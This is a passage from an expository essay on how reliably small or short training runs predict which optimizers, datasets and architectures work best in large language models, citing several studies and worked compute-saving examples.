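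Without such a rule, a laboratory can reject a good idea. Suppose a new optimizer lowers the loss by 0.02 at every size when tuned, and that missing the best learning rate by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.01. The increase grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings, so missing by a factor of four raises the loss by 0.04. If the laboratory copies the small model's learning rate to a model four times as wide, where the best rate is a quarter as high, the new optimizer's loss will be 0.02 higher than that of a baseline already tuned for the large model.

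### Choosing training data

The most thorough test of small experiments concerns the choice of training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better in the largest.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs. Each small run took about 2% as much compute as a full-size one, because larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for language models' predictions, 80% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between small and full-size results. The collection ranked first in the small runs would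 then give about 81% of the best one's advantage over the average.

About 60 of the 300 pairs were still ranked wrongly. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because full-size scores could vary between seeds by as much as 2 percentage points. Others may reflect real crossovers, where one collection is better for small models and another for large ones. A trend over several sizes might predict a crossover, which a ranking at one size can't do. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating such trends, but none gave better decisions for the same compute.

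Small models get almost every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy is little help in comparing collections of training data. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, the small models' scores identified the better collection for two programming tests about 80% of the time. The same change didn't help with mathematics.

In these tests, all models of the same size used the same settings, but a company would tune its large model for whichever data it chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore tuned the large models separately for each of 23 datasets. When the small models used a standard learning rate, their ranking of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned large models. In one case, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate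 reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset.

Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. They explain it with a single training step, which changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b$$

where a measures how well the training data matches the validation data, and b depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 1.1 and b = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the second lowers the loss more, by 0.0108 compared with 0.0099. At 0.2, the first does, by 0.16 compared with 0.14. A tiny learning rate makes the curvature term negligible, so the ranking depends on the data. The trick produces poor models, but their order is informative. It is evidence only about choosing data, and it obviously can't be used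 to compare learning rates.

Newer results are mixed. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used 512 training runs of 1-million-parameter models to predict which mixtures of text sources work best. Even its simplest formula ranked new mixtures in an order that correlated at 0.88 to 0.90 with their actual ranking at all three model sizes tested, up to 1 billion parameters.

When text is scarce, developers train on it several times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a failed attempt to predict the best number of repetitions from smaller models. The best number for a model with 50 million parameters was 16, and the trend from two smaller models pointed to 24 for one with 80 million, but the actual best was 8. Even a cautious shortlist of 16, 24 and 36 would have missed it, although the 80-million-parameter model was less than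 twice the size of the 50-million-parameter one.

### Architectures that change places

Rankings of architectures can also change with size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* compared ten designs at up to five sizes each. These are the scores of four of them on the SuperGLUE language tests:

| Parameters in the standard model | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated Transformer | Performer |
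|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | not tested |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at every larger one. A laboratory that tested only small models would have wrongly promoted it. The Performer, which approximates attention to save compute, was far behind even at the smallest size, so a test at that size would have been enough to reject it.

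The Gated Transformer uses a feed-forward block from the same family as SwiGLU, which later became standard. It scored higher than the standard model on SuperGLUE at four sizes but 4 points lower at 738 million parameters, even though its pretraining loss there was better. A lab that relied on that one score would have rejected a good idea, so a larger test isn't always more reliable than several small ones. The designs also shared a training recipe, so some that fell behind at larger sizes may only have needed different settings.

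The 2026 re-test of Transformer changes covered a smaller increase in model size, from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. Besides the seven promising changes described earlier, Zhao and colleagues retrained two failures, which failed again. Every change that finished training therefore still helped or hurt as it had at the smaller size, but the seven improvements ranked very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from sixth to first.

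With only seven changes, a correlation of −0.27 could easily be due to chance. At the smaller size, six of the seven scored within 0.3 percentage points of one another, which is about the typical difference between two runs of the same model. The small test couldn't reliably rank those six, so their new order at the larger size isn't evidence that their effects changed with size.

HybridNorm and two other changes broke down at the larger size. The other two had already done badly at 1.2 billion parameters, but HybridNorm had looked like an improvement. A small test can therefore miss a problem that appears only in deeper or wider models.

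### Runs that stop too early

Shortening a run also reduces the compute a test needs, but it can mislead even when the model is full-size. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. Some settings, such as a different weight decay, made the loss drop faster at first and then level off higher.

This is a problem for successive halving in its original form, which compares unfinished runs. When comparing optimizers, it is safer to give each round its own complete learning-rate schedule and restart the survivors, as the 48-unit tournament does. Early stopping seems less harmful when comparing training data, since unfinished runs in DataDecide led to decisions as good as those from finished runs that used the same compute.

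The optimizer that does best in a short run can fall behind in a longer one, even when the short run is complete. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon was the best optimizer with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at eight times. Large models now often train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount, so a small test should keep the planned ratio of data to parameters, even though this takes more compute.

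### Gains that grow with scale

A small test may measure an idea's effect correctly and still understate its value, because some gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range they measured. If a new idea's compute-equivalent gain grows as compute to the power 0.1, a 2% saving in a small test becomes a twofold gain with a thousand times as much compute. A 1.4-fold gain that shrinks as compute to the power −0.05 vanishes over the same increase in compute.

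A single small test would favour the second idea. Testing each idea at several sizes could reveal the trend, but the trend is hard to measure when the gain is close in size to the noise. The most important ideas may therefore be among the easiest to miss, unless researchers have a theoretical reason to expect a gain to grow and are willing to test it at a larger size.

### When to trust a cheap test

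Small tests are most reliable for sorting ideas into clear improvements, clear failures and a group that is too close to call. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) scores the predicted order only for ideas whose effect is larger than the noise, because any ranking of the rest is arbitrary. Similarly, a laboratory can promote every uncertain idea it has the resources to test, or rerun those ideas with more seeds.

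Lourie and colleagues recommend tuning carefully at a small size, checking that the loss falls with size as expected, and then scaling up whichever option did best. If the loss doesn't fall as expected, something is probably wrong with the settings or the code. They are wary of precise extrapolation because small errors compound, and the repetition study shows that this can happen quickly.

In one encouraging example, the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found on a small model also made a larger one train 11% faster. That is the combined effect of all 20, so some may have had no effect on the larger model or even slowed its training. The larger model was also still fairly small.

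Cheap tests save compute in a different way from screening on paper. The 1/p ceiling on screening assumes that every success still needs a test of fixed size, while small experiments reduce the size of the test. Take Karpathy's 700 changes and 20 successes, and suppose that a large test takes 100 times as much compute as a small one:

| Method | Compute, in small tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Large test of all 700 changes | 70,000 | none |
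| Perfect screen that uses no compute, then 20 large tests | 2,000 | 35 times |
| 700 small tests, then 20 large tests | 2,700 | 26 times |
| 700 small tests, then one large test of all 20 together | 800 | 88 times |

Small tests save more than the perfect screen here only if the laboratory can check the winners together. Checking them together is risky because one unstable change can ruin the run, and gains from the other changes can mask a harmful one. If the laboratory trusted the small tests completely, it could skip the large test and save a factor of 100. That limit is the ratio between the two test sizes, however rare good ideas are. Better rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones could raise the limit by making even smaller tests informative.
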